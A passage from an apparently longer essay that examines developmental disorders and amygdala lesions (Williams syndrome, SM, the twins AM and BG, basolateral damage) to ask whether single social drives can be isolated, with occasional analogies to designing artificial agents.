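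But the developmental group also made other errors 5.7% of the time, which the adults with brain damage did not make. Friedmann and Gvion attribute these to a poor knowledge of written words, which the readers had never had a proper chance to build up. They regard this as a side effect and do not count it against residual normality. Even a side effect is a problem for anyone who wants to treat these readers as typical readers with one part removed, because the rest of their reading system has not developed as usual.

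A selective deficit may also have a widespread cause. Geneticists traced a form of deafness through eight generations of a Costa Rican family, whose hearing loss began around age 10 and was complete by 30. The faulty gene helps control the internal scaffolding of cells in many parts of the body, but the fault is slight, and only the hair cells of the ear are sensitive enough for it to matter. Someone who knew only the symptoms might have inferred a gene for hearing. In the same way, a person might lack sympathy because of a slight, widespread fault to which sympathy happens to be especially sensitive.

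### Three kinds of compensation

Patrick Juola compares the brain to a car with badly aligned front wheels. The tyres make more noise, so the driver turns up the radio. The radio is now louder than normal, although nothing is wrong with it. Compensation in people can also occur outside the faulty system. Another brain area may take over, the person may use a different strategy, or other people may change the environment.

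Language is the best-known case of one brain area taking over another's function. In about 95% of adults, the left hemisphere does most of the processing of grammar and meaning. Damage there in adulthood often causes aphasia, while damage to the right hemisphere usually does not. Thomas and Richardson report that when the damage comes before about five to seven years of age, children recover and acquire language within the normal range. Once these children are adults, researchers find either no obvious effect of which side was damaged or a disadvantage that only subtle tests detect.

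The right hemisphere may build a new language system in these children, or it may reuse structures from infancy, when both hemispheres respond to words. In one study, the brain's electrical response to single words was spread over both sides at 13 to 17 months and had shifted to the left by 20 months. A third possibility is that the right hemisphere always has some language ability that the left normally suppresses. Rhesus monkeys show evidence of such suppression, as their right temporal lobe responds more strongly to monkey calls after surgeons disconnect it from the left hemisphere.

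Recovery from early brain damage can weaken abilities that the damage did not directly affect. Early damage to the left hemisphere can impair spatial abilities as well as language, and Levine and colleagues attribute this to crowding, in which healthy tissue takes on the functions of the damaged area in addition to its own. These effects may take years to appear. In one study, children with early damage to a limited area of the brain had a lower average IQ than other children after the age of seven, but not before. A psychologist who tested an adult with early left-hemisphere damage might find weak spatial skills and look for a fault in the areas that normally support them, although the original damage was elsewhere.

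These comparisons are observational, and early and late injuries often differ in cause and extent as well as timing. The comparisons also concern language, which the other hemisphere seems unusually well equipped to help with. They show that residual normality can fail in human brains, but we cannot infer from them how often it fails for social drives.

A different strategy is harder to detect because the score may be normal. A child who cannot sound out letters may recognise familiar words as wholes and do well on a test that contains only those words, but would struggle with invented ones. Similarly, many people with Williams syndrome recognise faces more by single features than by their overall arrangement. To detect such a strategy, researchers need test items on which the usual strategy and the substitute give different results. A test of sympathy might use a situation in which the considerate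 response does not follow from any familiar rule.

A person may reach a typical result without the usual ability when the environment adapts. Most infants start to move around by themselves at about 8 to 10 months, and several changes in social behaviour and thinking follow, such as looking to adults for guidance about unfamiliar things. Among infants aged eight and a half months, researchers found these changes in those who could crawl but not in those who could not. Infants who could not crawl but had a baby walker also showed the changes. In Chinese families that restricted infants' movement, the changes came several months late. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith take this as evidence that the changes are triggered by the experience of moving about and do not simply follow a genetic timetable.

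Medical treatment can have a similar effect. People with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Without treatment it accumulates and damages the brain, but a low-phenylalanine diet started soon after birth prevents most of the harm. Subtle problems with planning and self-control can remain, and they vary with the age at which the child was exposed to high levels. Two people with the same genetic fault can have very different abilities because of what they ate as children.

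Parents and teachers presumably rewarded Byrnes's capable sociopaths for acceptable behaviour and punished some of their misbehaviour, and laws still give them reasons to control themselves. Their success shows that a person can manage without much sympathy in those surroundings. A designer who omitted sympathy from an artificial agent would have to ask which of those supports the agent would have, and whether it would respond to them as a person does.

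## From a gene deletion to a social component: Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome looks like a promising case for isolating a social drive. People with the syndrome tend to seek out other people, including strangers, although most have an intellectual disability. If social drives have adjustable settings, as Byrnes suggests, people with Williams syndrome might have one set unusually high. Researchers also know which stretch of DNA is missing, so they can hope to trace a path from genes to brain to drive.

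### One deletion with many effects

People normally have two copies of chromosome 7. In Williams syndrome, one copy is missing a short stretch of 25 to 27 genes in the region 7q11.23, as Kozel, Barak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Williams syndrome*. The deletion usually arises by chance when an egg or sperm forms, and about one child in 7,500 is born with it.

Williams syndrome affects most of the body. People with the syndrome tend to be short, with a broad forehead, full cheeks and a small chin. Many have narrowed arteries and high blood pressure, and diabetes is common in adulthood. About three quarters of older children and adults have an IQ below 70, and most of the rest score between 70 and 79 or have more specific problems. *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?* (Järvinen and Bellugi, 2013) puts the average at 50 to 60. But individual IQs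 range from 20 to 106, according to *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*, a 2026 language study.

A stroke destroys one area of a developed brain, whereas the Williams syndrome deletion is present in every cell from the start of life. The deletion generally reduces the output of the missing genes rather than eliminating it, because the other chromosome still carries a copy of each. Some of these genes also control other genes. Kozel and colleagues report changes in gene activity across the whole genome and attribute 10–20% of the disturbance in the relevant pathways to a single gene, GTF2I. The brain does not resemble a typical one with a part removed, because it is about 20% smaller than usual and its neurons are abnormal in size, density and orientation, as Karmiloff-Smith (2001) notes in *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes*.

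ELN is the gene whose effects are best understood. It makes elastin, the protein that lets tissue stretch and recoil. People with a fault in ELN alone develop the same artery disease as people with Williams syndrome, so the link between gene and symptom is about as firm as such links get. But losing one copy also affects the skin and lungs, and probably the voice. The effects also vary widely. About 20% of people with the syndrome need treatment for a narrowing just above the heart, while 30–40% have little or no narrowing there. We should expect the effects of several genes on friendliness to vary at least as much as the effects of this one gene on an artery.

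A widespread cause can still have a selective effect, as in the Costa Rican family whose faulty gene harmed only their hearing. A single mental component could therefore still be responsible for the sociability, even though the deletion is broad. But because of that breadth, the genetics can't establish such a component without detailed evidence from behaviour.

### Spared and impaired modules

The claim that Williams syndrome separates the mind into modules was first based on very few cases. *Explicit Oral Narrative Intervention for Students with Williams Syndrome* describes an early and influential study that presented three adolescents as cases of a dissociation between language and other thinking. Later studies used much larger groups. People with the syndrome spoke fluently and often scored in the normal range on tests of face recognition, but they got the lowest possible scores on matching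 the slope of one line to another. Some psychologists concluded that the modules for language and faces were intact and the module for space was broken. Landau and Ferrara (2013), in *Space and language in Williams syndrome*, describe the early inference that a few genes could affect one cognitive system without affecting the others.

Pinker paired this profile with that of specific language impairment, in which children have trouble with language but no obvious problem with their general intelligence, social behaviour or nervous system. He argued that the two formed a "genetic double dissociation", with genes impairing grammar and sparing intelligence in specific language impairment and doing the reverse in Williams syndrome.

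He also made a more exact claim about verbs. In his theory, the mind forms regular past tenses such as "talked" with a rule, and retrieves irregular ones such as "went" from a memory that works by association. On this account, children with specific language impairment have a faulty rule system and should do badly on regular verbs, while people with Williams syndrome have a faulty memory for words and should do badly on irregular verbs. Psychologists could test these predictions, and explicit predictions of this kind had made KF's case so informative.

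### The past-tense dispute

Clahsen and Almazan tested four children with Williams syndrome in 1998 and found the predicted weakness in irregular verbs. But typical children also find irregular verbs harder than regular ones, and children with Williams syndrome learn language late, so a twelve-year-old who speaks like a seven-year-old will make the same mistakes as a seven-year-old. The scores were also unstable. Two of the four children got 14% of the irregular verbs right in one test and 44% in another.

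Thomas, Grant and colleagues (2001), in *Past tense formation in Williams syndrome*, repeated the work with 21 people aged 10 to 53, 18 of whom could do the tasks, and compared them with 46 typical children and adults. In the main task, the experimenter read out a sentence such as "Every day I swim in the pool", and the participant had to complete a matching sentence about yesterday. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

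| Group | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome | 76.7 | 52.0 | 24.7 |
| Age 6 | 73.8 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Age 8 | 94.4 | 68.6 | 25.8 |
| Age 10 | 97.5 | 76.4 | 21.1 |
| Adults | 98.0 | 95.5 | 2.5 |

The people with Williams syndrome were 22 years old on average. Their gap between regular and irregular verbs was ten times as large as that of typical adults, a striking weakness in irregular verbs by that comparison, but it was ordinary compared with that of eight-year-olds.

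When Thomas and colleagues controlled for actual age, the Williams group had a significantly greater deficit on irregular verbs than on regular ones. They then controlled for verbal mental age, the age at which the average child gets the same score on verbal tests. The group still did somewhat worse overall, but the extra deficit on irregular verbs was no longer significant (p = 0.39). With 18 people, they could have missed a small extra deficit.

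The Williams group was not ahead of its matched controls on regular verbs. This counts against an objection that a defender of Pinker might raise, that the researchers measured verbal mental age with tests that depend on vocabulary, so matching the groups on it could conceal a fault in memory for words. If it had, the Williams group should have done better than the controls on regular verbs, because its rule system would be older and healthier than its vocabulary.

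Clahsen and Almazan also argued from invented verbs. Their participants with Williams syndrome rarely changed "crive" to "crove" by analogy with "drive", which suggested a weak associative memory, while their typical children did so 68% and 75% of the time. But these typical children were the unusual group. In another laboratory, typical children of similar age made this change only about 10% of the time on the same task, and the children in Thomas and colleagues' study made it 6–10% of the time.

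The Williams group also had trouble with the regular past tense, the supposedly spared half of the system. When asked for the past tense of invented verbs such as "brop", which resemble no irregular verb, they added "-ed" 57% of the time, compared with 93% for eight-year-olds. The weakness remained after the researchers allowed for verbal mental age. An intact rule should apply to new verbs as easily as to old ones. The Williams group also did better on common regular verbs than on rare ones, which in Pinker's theory is a sign that someone is relying on memory. The typical groups showed no such effect. These results are evidence against both a spared rule and simple delay.

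Thomas and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome learn language from unusually detailed representations of sound. When a neural network was trained on exaggerated differences between speech sounds, it learned late, seemed to have a special problem with irregular verbs and generalised poorly to new verbs. Slowing an ordinary network's learning did not reproduce the poor generalisation. As in the simulations of early damage, a single system could produce what looked like a selective loss.

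The averages hide large differences between participants. In the main task, one person got 94% of regular verbs right but less than 30% of irregular ones. Another got everything right, a third got less than 25% of either kind, and a fourth got about 55% of both. A researcher who had tested only one of these people would have drawn a different conclusion about the syndrome depending on which one it was.

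Specific language impairment, the other half of Pinker's pair, is no firmer as evidence. In *Can Developmental Disorders Reveal the Component Parts of the Human Language Faculty?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2005) describe three competing kinds of theory, in which the cause is a problem with grammar itself, with processing information in general, or with a memory system that also serves other skills. Hopes for a language gene centred on the KE family in London, in which a fault in the gene FOXP2 causes severe speech and language problems. But affected relatives also have trouble moving their faces and producing rhythms with their hands. *What Causes Specific Language Impairment in Children?* points out that FOXP2 regulates other genes and influences the development of many organs.

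In *Nativism, neuroconstructivism, and developmental disorder*, the philosopher Philip Gerrans (2002) argues more generally that either no genetically specified module for syntax exists, or one exists but develops so abnormally in Williams syndrome that we can learn nothing about the normal module from it. This goes slightly too far, since an abnormal module might still share some features with a normal one, but researchers would have to show which.

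### How the comparison group decides what looks spared

The whole Williams profile, like the past-tense results, depends on whom researchers compare with whom. People with the syndrome do worse than typical people of their own age at nearly everything, including language. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith point out that their language seems impressive for people with such low IQs but ordinary for people of their mental age. Most of those with large vocabularies and good grammar have a mental age of seven to nine, and typical children of that age already speak well. People with the syndrome have trouble with harder grammar. In a sample of 77, only 18% passed the part of a comprehension test that covered relative clauses.

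Researchers match by mental age to remove the effects of general delay, but a person with an uneven profile has several mental ages. In Thomas and colleagues' sample, the average mental age was 7 years 11 months on verbal tests and 5 years 6 months on spatial ones. The true spatial average is probably lower, because the tests could not measure a mental age below five, and eight of the 21 people scored at that floor. Another group of researchers found that children with Williams syndrome used more complex sentences than their spatial ability predicted, but simpler ones than their vocabulary predicted. Their grammar was therefore a strength or a weakness depending on the test used for matching.

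Matching by mental age also does not equalise experience. A man of 30 with a mental age of seven has heard about four times as many years of conversation as a child of seven. If he does as well as the child, he may have reached that level by a slower or different process.

Many studies use people with Down syndrome as the comparison group, including *Linking Cognitive Neuroscience and Molecular Genetics*, which draws on a database of about 100 people with Williams syndrome. The comparison makes sense because the two groups have similar IQs, so if people with Williams syndrome speak much better, a low IQ alone cannot determine how well someone speaks. But people with Down syndrome have particular difficulty with language and less difficulty with spatial tasks. The comparison therefore makes language in Williams syndrome look better, and spatial ability look worse, than a comparison with typical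 children of the same mental age would.

The gap between verbal and spatial ability is nevertheless real, and defenders of the modular view rely on it. The linguist's blog post *More on Modularity* (2013) discusses a paper by Musolino and Landau that contrasts severe spatial impairment with fluent, well-structured language. A verbal mental age more than two years ahead of the spatial one is evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different things, but it doesn't show that either ability is normal or that the difference existed at birth.

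### Infants with a different profile

If the deletion broke some modules and spared others, the adult pattern should already be present in infancy. Adults with Williams syndrome have larger vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but are worse with numbers. *Cognitive modularity and genetic disorders* (Paterson et al., 1999) tested this prediction, and *Language and number in Down syndrome* (Paterson, 2001) gives a fuller account. The infants with Williams syndrome were about two and a half years old on average, with a mental age of about 16 months. The researchers compared them with infants with Down syndrome, typical children of the same age and typical infants of the same mental age.

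In the language experiment, each infant saw two pictures while an experimenter named one of them. All four groups looked longer at the named picture. Infants with Williams and Down syndromes performed similarly, at about the level of the younger typical infants. In the number experiment, infants saw a series of cards that each showed two objects, then two new cards, one with two objects and one with three. Typical infants and those with Williams syndrome looked longer at the three objects, which suggests that they noticed the change in number, while infants with Down syndrome showed no such preference.

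Paterson also tested small groups of older children and adults. Those with Williams syndrome had better vocabularies for their age than those with Down syndrome. When choosing the larger of two sets of dots, those with Down syndrome took longer when the numbers were close together, as is usual, but those with Williams syndrome did not show this pattern reliably. Among the infants, those with Williams syndrome had done better on number, and neither group had done better on language. Paterson and colleagues called the change within Williams syndrome a double dissociation, because language starts out poor and improves relative to other abilities, while number does the opposite.

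Neither experiment is conclusive. The language analysis included only objects that parents said their child already knew, so it could not show a difference in vocabulary size, although a separate parent questionnaire showed that both groups knew fewer words than the typical children. Telling two objects from three may also use a different ability from comparing larger sets of dots. The adults and infants were different people, and only a study that follows the same children could show a profile changing. But the results remove the main reason for assuming that an adult's strengths and weaknesses were there from the start.

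### Normal face scores from a different process

Face recognition seemed the clearest case of a spared module. People with Williams syndrome tend to score in the normal range on the Benton test, in which they see one face and pick out the same person among six other photographs taken at different angles.

Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues suspected that people with Williams syndrome might reach normal scores by an unusual process. They divided the test items into those that people can solve from a single feature, such as the eyes, and those that require attention to the arrangement of the whole face. People with Williams syndrome did as well as controls on the single-feature items but performed at chance on the others. The second kind of item may be harder, so this result alone would leave some doubt about whether the process is unusual.

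Another experiment avoids that problem by turning the same faces upside down. Typical people get worse at recognising them, because they can no longer use the overall arrangement. People with Williams syndrome recognised upright and inverted faces equally well, as one would expect if they relied on features for both. In recordings of brain activity, typical people responded differently to human faces, monkey faces and cars, while people with Williams syndrome responded to all three in the same way.

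An engineer who saw only the Benton scores might conclude that the deletion leaves the face-processing component intact. The later experiments suggest that the component had developed differently, or that something else was processing faces in its place. Face processing and the social profile could also influence each other, because an unusual interest in faces could affect how someone learns to process them, and how they process faces could affect how interesting or threatening faces seem.

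### Why people with the syndrome approach strangers

Sociability in Williams syndrome is uneven. People with the syndrome start conversations eagerly but have trouble keeping them going and making friends. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith report that they are warm towards adults but awkward with other children or uninterested in them, and that they are sensitive to people's emotions but have difficulty respecting their personal space. The deletion therefore does not increase social ability in general.

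Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people with Williams syndrome approach strangers. They may find company unusually rewarding. They may fail to recognise or react to social threats. They may feel the same wish to approach as anyone else but be less able to hold back. Or they may do it because an intellectual disability makes it harder to learn whom to trust. Only the first explanation involves a stronger drive of the kind a designer might copy.

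Some of the best-known evidence fits all four explanations because it compares people with Williams syndrome to people of the same age who do not have an intellectual disability. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* reports that people with Williams syndrome rate unfamiliar faces as more approachable than these controls do, and more often choose to approach faces that look untrustworthy. Young children might also misjudge a suspicious face.

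Kleberg, Willfors and colleagues (2023), in *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, used a better comparison. They tested 25 people with Williams syndrome, 24 with other genetic conditions that cause intellectual disability without unusual sociability, and 56 typical people. Participants repeatedly chose between two balloons and had to learn which won more often. One won two thirds of the time and the other one third. A win showed a smiling woman in one round and a pile of gold coins in the other. A loss always showed a large X.

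The smile improved learning only in the Williams group. To see how, the researchers fitted a model in which a person keeps an estimated value V for each balloon. After each choice, the value of the chosen balloon changes by

α(r − V),

where α is the speed of learning and r is the value of the outcome. A win counts as 1 − d and a loss as −d. If d is 0.5, the two have equal weight. If d is 0.7, a win is worth 0.3 and a loss −0.7, so the person learns mainly from losses. With coins, people with Williams syndrome tended to learn how to avoid losses and changed their choices erratically. With smiles, they gave more weight to wins and chose more consistently.

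This is good evidence that a smile has a special effect in the syndrome. Neither weak threat detection nor poor self-control predicts that a smile would help someone choose a balloon, and the comparison group makes intellectual disability alone an unlikely cause. But the smile may have helped by holding people's attention rather than by being more rewarding. Most participants did the task at home, where parents or support staff assisted those in the Williams and comparison groups, but eight of the 24 people in the comparison group and two of the 25 in the Williams group did it in a research facility. Everyone played both rounds, so the setting cannot easily explain why the Williams group did better with smiles, though it may have affected the difference between groups. Choosing balloons is also very different from approaching a stranger in the street.

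Measurements of the body's responses give mixed support to the reward explanation. In one experiment that Järvinen and Bellugi review, skin responses to faces faded with repetition in typical people but not in people with Williams syndrome, as if the faces stayed new to them. People with the syndrome also had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, and those with the highest levels were the most inclined to approach others but had poorer everyday social skills. One heart-rate study reported that the heart slows when people with the syndrome see faces, and another that it speeds up.

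There is also evidence for the threat explanation. When people with Williams syndrome see negative expressions, their pupils widen less than those of controls. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* cites a brain-imaging study in which amygdala responses to fearful faces were related to how readily people approached strangers. However, people with the syndrome do not generally lack fear. Of the 22 whom Kleberg and colleagues interviewed, 15 had a current anxiety disorder. Their anxiety is mostly about things other than people, so any weakness in responding to threats would have to be specific to social threats. It would also have to arise after the face has been noticed, because people with the syndrome still detect fearful faces among neutral ones in the usual way, as the title of *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of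 fearful faces among neutral faces* indicates.

That paper also sets out the case for weak inhibition, which is based on differences in the frontal lobes and on problems with planning and self-control like those in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Many people have such problems without treating every stranger as a friend, so weak inhibition is unlikely to be the whole cause. It could still explain why people with Williams syndrome so often act on their strong interest in others.

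These four explanations can all be partly right, and the mix may differ from person to person. A stronger response to social reward has the most direct support from a controlled comparison, and intellectual disability by itself has the least. But someone with an ordinary response to social reward, little sense of social threat and poor self-control could behave much like someone with a stronger response, and a questionnaire about friendliness would not distinguish them.

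### What single genes can show

A few people lack only some of the genes in the region, so studying them can separate the genes' effects better than studying people with the full syndrome. LIMK1 was an early candidate for the cause of the spatial problem. Geneticists found a family in which some members had lost LIMK1 and the elastin gene and had spatial difficulties, and newspapers announced a gene for spatial cognition. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues then examined four people with partial deletions that included LIMK1. None had the Williams pattern of much weaker spatial than verbal ability. One was studying engineering at university, and another, an eight-year-old girl, was above average in every area despite lacking 13 of the 17 genes then known in the region. Losing LIMK1 is therefore not enough to cause the spatial problem, but it may contribute, since variation in the gene has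 been linked to spatial ability in the general population.

The main candidate genes for sociability are GTF2I and its neighbour GTF2IRD1. Kozel and colleagues summarise what happens when people lose different parts of the region.

| Genes lost | Intellectual disability | Indiscriminate approach to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Both GTF2I and GTF2IRD1 | Typical | Typical |
| GTF2IRD1 but not GTF2I | Not typical | Not typical, but more approach to familiar people |
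| Neither | Not typical | Not typical |

This pattern suggests that GTF2I plays a large part in how readily people approach strangers. It also links the gene to intellectual disability. In one family, everyone with an extra copy of GTF2I had an intellectual disability, while relatives with the usual two copies had average intelligence. Such families are rare, and researchers have assessed them in different ways. But so far the human evidence does not show a gene that raises sociability without affecting intelligence, as an independent genetic setting for sociability would.

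Researchers have more control in mice, where they can change one gene at a time. Mice with one copy of Gtf2i, the mouse version of the gene, stay interested in an unfamiliar mouse for longer than usual. When researchers deleted the gene only in excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, the mice became unusually sociable. They also moved poorly and had abnormal myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. A drug that improved the myelin returned their movement and social behaviour to normal. The gene affected sociability through myelin, which many kinds of brain circuits need, so the gene is a poor guide to where a social drive is or how it works.

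If Gtf2i set the strength of a social drive, a third copy should make mice less sociable. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* reports that deleting a copy reliably made mice more sociable, but it reports no evidence that an extra copy made them less so. Kozel and colleagues cite other mouse studies in which social behaviour and anxiety varied with the number of copies. Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement, since a mouse can avoid company out of either anxiety or lack of interest.

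People can also have a third copy of the whole region, a condition called 7q11.23 duplication syndrome. Many genes that are less active in Williams syndrome are more active in this condition, and vice versa. Autism is nevertheless more common than usual in both conditions. The opposite changes in gene activity might have suggested opposite social behaviour, with autism common in one condition and rare in the other.

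### The overlap with autism

Kozel and colleagues report estimates that 12–20% of people with Williams syndrome have autism, and four of the 22 people assessed in Kleberg and colleagues' study had the diagnosis. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that autistic traits occur in some people with the syndrome and vary in degree. Trouble with the practical use of language is much more consistent. People with the syndrome may speak fluently but wander off topic, miss the other person's cues or fail to adjust what they say to the situation.

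The review is based on nine studies of very uneven quality, found in a search that ended in December 2022, and adds a few later ones for context. One of these, from 2024, again found raised autistic symptoms in a subgroup. The review also warns that these difficulties are not specific to autism, since an intellectual disability or a language impairment could produce many of them. A questionnaire designed to detect autism may therefore count the effects of either as autistic symptoms. Rare variants elsewhere in the genome may help explain why only some people with the deletion have marked autistic traits.

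The overlap is a problem for any account that places Williams syndrome and autism at opposite ends of a single scale of sociability, but less so for the idea of a separate drive towards company. According to Kozel and colleagues, most people with both diagnoses are what clinicians call "active but odd", meaning that they approach others readily but in unusual ways, and few are aloof. They appear to want company while lacking some of the skills to manage it. This supports a distinction between social motivation and social skill. But the motivation might come from one drive or several, and we can't tell which because the deletion alters too many things at once.

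## From a focal lesion to a function: the amygdala

Damage confined to the two amygdalae is much closer to removing a single part of the brain than the Williams syndrome deletion is. Most of the best-studied cases result from Urbach-Wiethe disease, an inherited disorder that thickens the skin and often leaves calcium deposits in the amygdalae. Researchers have tested the same few patients for over thirty years and have revised their ideas about the amygdala several times.

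### SM and fearful faces

In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that SM could not identify fear in photographs of faces. She could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces but not a frightened one, according to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*. The obvious conclusion was that the amygdala recognises fear in other people.

The review places her damage very early in life, while Medical News Today reports that the disease destroyed her amygdalae in late childhood. Patients whose damage comes later in life can recognise fearful faces normally. Adolphs and colleagues therefore suggested instead that people need the amygdala to learn what fear looks like, but not to remember it afterwards.

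Their next major experiment with SM counted against both ideas. In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005), Adolphs and colleagues showed her small, randomly chosen pieces of faces and identified which pieces her answers depended on. Healthy people relied heavily on the eyes, but SM hardly used them. Recordings of her gaze showed that she seldom looked at the eyes, whatever the expression. Her recognition of fear suffered most because wide eyes are its clearest sign, whereas people can recognise a smile from the mouth. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as healthy people did. Without the instruction, her old way of looking and the impairment returned.

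Telling someone where to look does not teach them what fear looks like, so SM must already have known. Her drawings fit this account less well, because we might expect someone who knows what frightened eyes look like to be able to draw them. The result also comes from one patient, and few others have had a comparable test. As *The independence of expression and identity in face-processing* notes, most studies of such patients recorded whether they could categorise an expression, not how they examined the face.

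Patients with damage to both amygdalae also rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do. Adolphs and colleagues later attributed this too to a failure to use signs of threat around the eyes. A person can therefore seem unusually friendly without a stronger drive towards company, as may be the case in Williams syndrome.

In *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat*, monkeys with lesions had a much weaker preference for looking at the eyes, though they still looked at them more than at other features. The researchers suggest that the amygdala assigns value to social cues such as another animal's gaze, and that this value guides attention. If so, the amygdala works more like a reward term than like a component that only recognises expressions. But the same looking pattern could arise if the amygdala directed the gaze to the eyes by reflex,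 without assigning them value.

Other patients weaken the original claim further. According to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, about half of reported patients with amygdala lesions recognise fear in faces normally. The review also describes SM as showing a normal range of emotion in company, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's description of her as more or less lacking negative social emotions.

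### Panic without an amygdala

Journalists called SM the "woman with no fear". Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested that description in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013). They studied SM, who was 44, and the identical twins AM and BG. The same disease had damaged the amygdalae of all three women. Each woman took one deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that they gasped for air and tried to tear off their masks while their heart rates shot up. Afterwards they called the feeling panic and said it was completely new to them.

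All three patients had a panic attack, compared with three of the 12 healthy people who took the same test. If the lesion made no difference, all three patients would be among the six people who panicked only about 4% of the time. The amygdala may therefore normally restrain this kind of panic, but three patients are too few to establish that.

The researchers had expected the opposite result. One of them, John Wemmie, had shown in 2009 that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear. Like KF, the patients were informative because they did something a serious theory had ruled out. Their panic shows that people can feel fear without a working amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues proposed that the amygdala matters for fear of threats in the outside world, such as snakes, but not for fear that starts inside the body.

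On this account, SM still had the capacity for fear but had lost many of the usual routes to it, so a designer who left out a fear term to copy her would be omitting a capacity she still had.

### Twins with similar lesions

In both twins, calcium deposits fill the whole basolateral part of the amygdala and most of the rest, according to *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*. The neighboring hippocampus has only mild deposits along the border. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* reports that BG has average intelligence and normal memory, and that some of her central amygdala survives.

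The twins were born with the faulty gene, but that doesn't show when they lost their amygdalae. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease (UWD)*, note that deposits are more common in older patients and describe a 19-year-old man with the disease but no significant calcification in the brain. BG had an epileptic seizure at 12, so her brain may already have changed by then.

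Despite their similar lesions and shared genes, the twins have different abilities. Benjamin Becker and colleagues reported in *Fear processing and social networking in the absence of a functional amygdala* (2012) that AM recognised fearful faces normally but BG did not. AM's startle response to a loud noise also changed in the usual way when she looked at frightening scenes, and she had a normal number of social contacts. BG differed from healthy people on both measures.

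When AM saw fearful faces in a scanner, she showed unusually strong activity in the left premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, and in the lower parietal lobes on both sides. These regions are active both when people perform an action and when they watch someone else perform it. Becker and colleagues proposed that these regions compensate for AM's missing amygdala, perhaps by simulating the expressions she sees.

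This is plausible, but it explains a difference between two people after the fact. The extra activity might result from recognising fear rather than make it possible. BG also took an anticonvulsant until 2006, while AM never had a seizure, so epilepsy or its treatment could have contributed to the difference.

Compensation has not made AM's behaviour normal in every way. In *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions* (Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan, 2015), people searched a crowd of faces for an angry or a happy one. The 16 healthy participants found angry faces faster than happy ones, but the twins found happy faces faster. The twins also behaved less anxiously than 17 healthy women in a test in which pursuing a reward meant risking a loss. That comparison is slightly weaker, because the researchers tested the twins in Bonn and the other women in Zurich.

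Neither twin has a general problem recognising fear. In *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion* (Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan, 2013), both classified emotions in voices normally and were better than healthy people at telling a fearful voice from a neutral one. BG's difficulty is therefore with faces, as SM's was.

AM shows that a brain can recognise fearful faces without a working amygdala. But we can't infer from her success what the amygdala normally contributes, just as we can't infer what an ablated part of a language model normally does when the model recovers without it. BG's failure to recognise fearful faces doesn't show that the amygdala is necessary either, since her sister AM can recognise them without it.

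### Damage to the basolateral part alone

The amygdala has several parts. The basolateral part receives much of the amygdala's input from the cortex, while the central part sends signals to the brainstem, which controls reactions such as startling and freezing. In a small group of South Africans, Urbach-Wiethe disease has damaged the basolateral part on both sides but left the central part working. Like the twins, these patients inherited the disease, and the date of their damage is just as uncertain.

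David Terburg, Barak Morgan and colleagues tested five of them in *Hypervigilance for fear after basolateral amygdala damage in humans* (2012). The patients looked longer at the eyes of fearful faces than healthy people did and were better at recognising fear, the opposite of SM's problem on both measures.

| Patients | Damage to both amygdalae | When the damage arose | Recognition of fear in faces |
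|---|---|---|---|
| SM | Nearly complete | In childhood | Poor, but normal when told to look at the eyes |
| AM | All of the basolateral part and most of the rest | Unknown | Normal |
| BG | All of the basolateral part and most of the rest | Unknown | Poor |
| Five South Africans | Basolateral part only | Unknown | Better than healthy people |

If the amygdala were one component for noticing fear, losing half of it should have a milder effect than losing all of it, not the opposite effect. Research on rodents suggests that this happens because the basolateral part can inhibit the central part. Someone who loses only the basolateral part may overreact to threats because it no longer inhibits the central part, while SM has lost both.

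*The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in people and rats. When a threat was close but avoidable, patients with basolateral damage startled more strongly than healthy people. Rats did the same when the researchers temporarily silenced their basolateral amygdala, and they also froze more and escaped less. The rats' brains had developed normally and had no time to reorganise before the test, so a long history of disease cannot explain their behaviour.

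The effects on generosity are harder to interpret. *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that patients with basolateral damage were less generous than healthy people and showed steeper social discounting, meaning that their generosity fell more sharply as the other person became less close to them. Researchers often describe social discounting with the formula

v = V/(1 + kN),

where V is what a gift would be worth if it went to oneself, v is what it is worth to the giver when someone else receives it, N is how distant that person is, and k sets how quickly the value falls. Suppose the closest person has N = 1 and an acquaintance has N = 20. Doubling k from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the value of a gift to the closest person only from 95% to 91% of V, but lowers the value of a gift to the acquaintance from 50% to 33%. The lesion might therefore leave concern for close friends almost unchanged.

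Yet *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk et al., 2013) found that patients with this damage entrusted nearly twice as much money to strangers as healthy people did. The strangers could send some of the money back, but the patients did not expect a larger return than the healthy people did. The same kind of damage seems to make people more or less generous depending on the test, so it is a poor guide to whether generosity can be adjusted separately.

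### Fibres passing through a lesion

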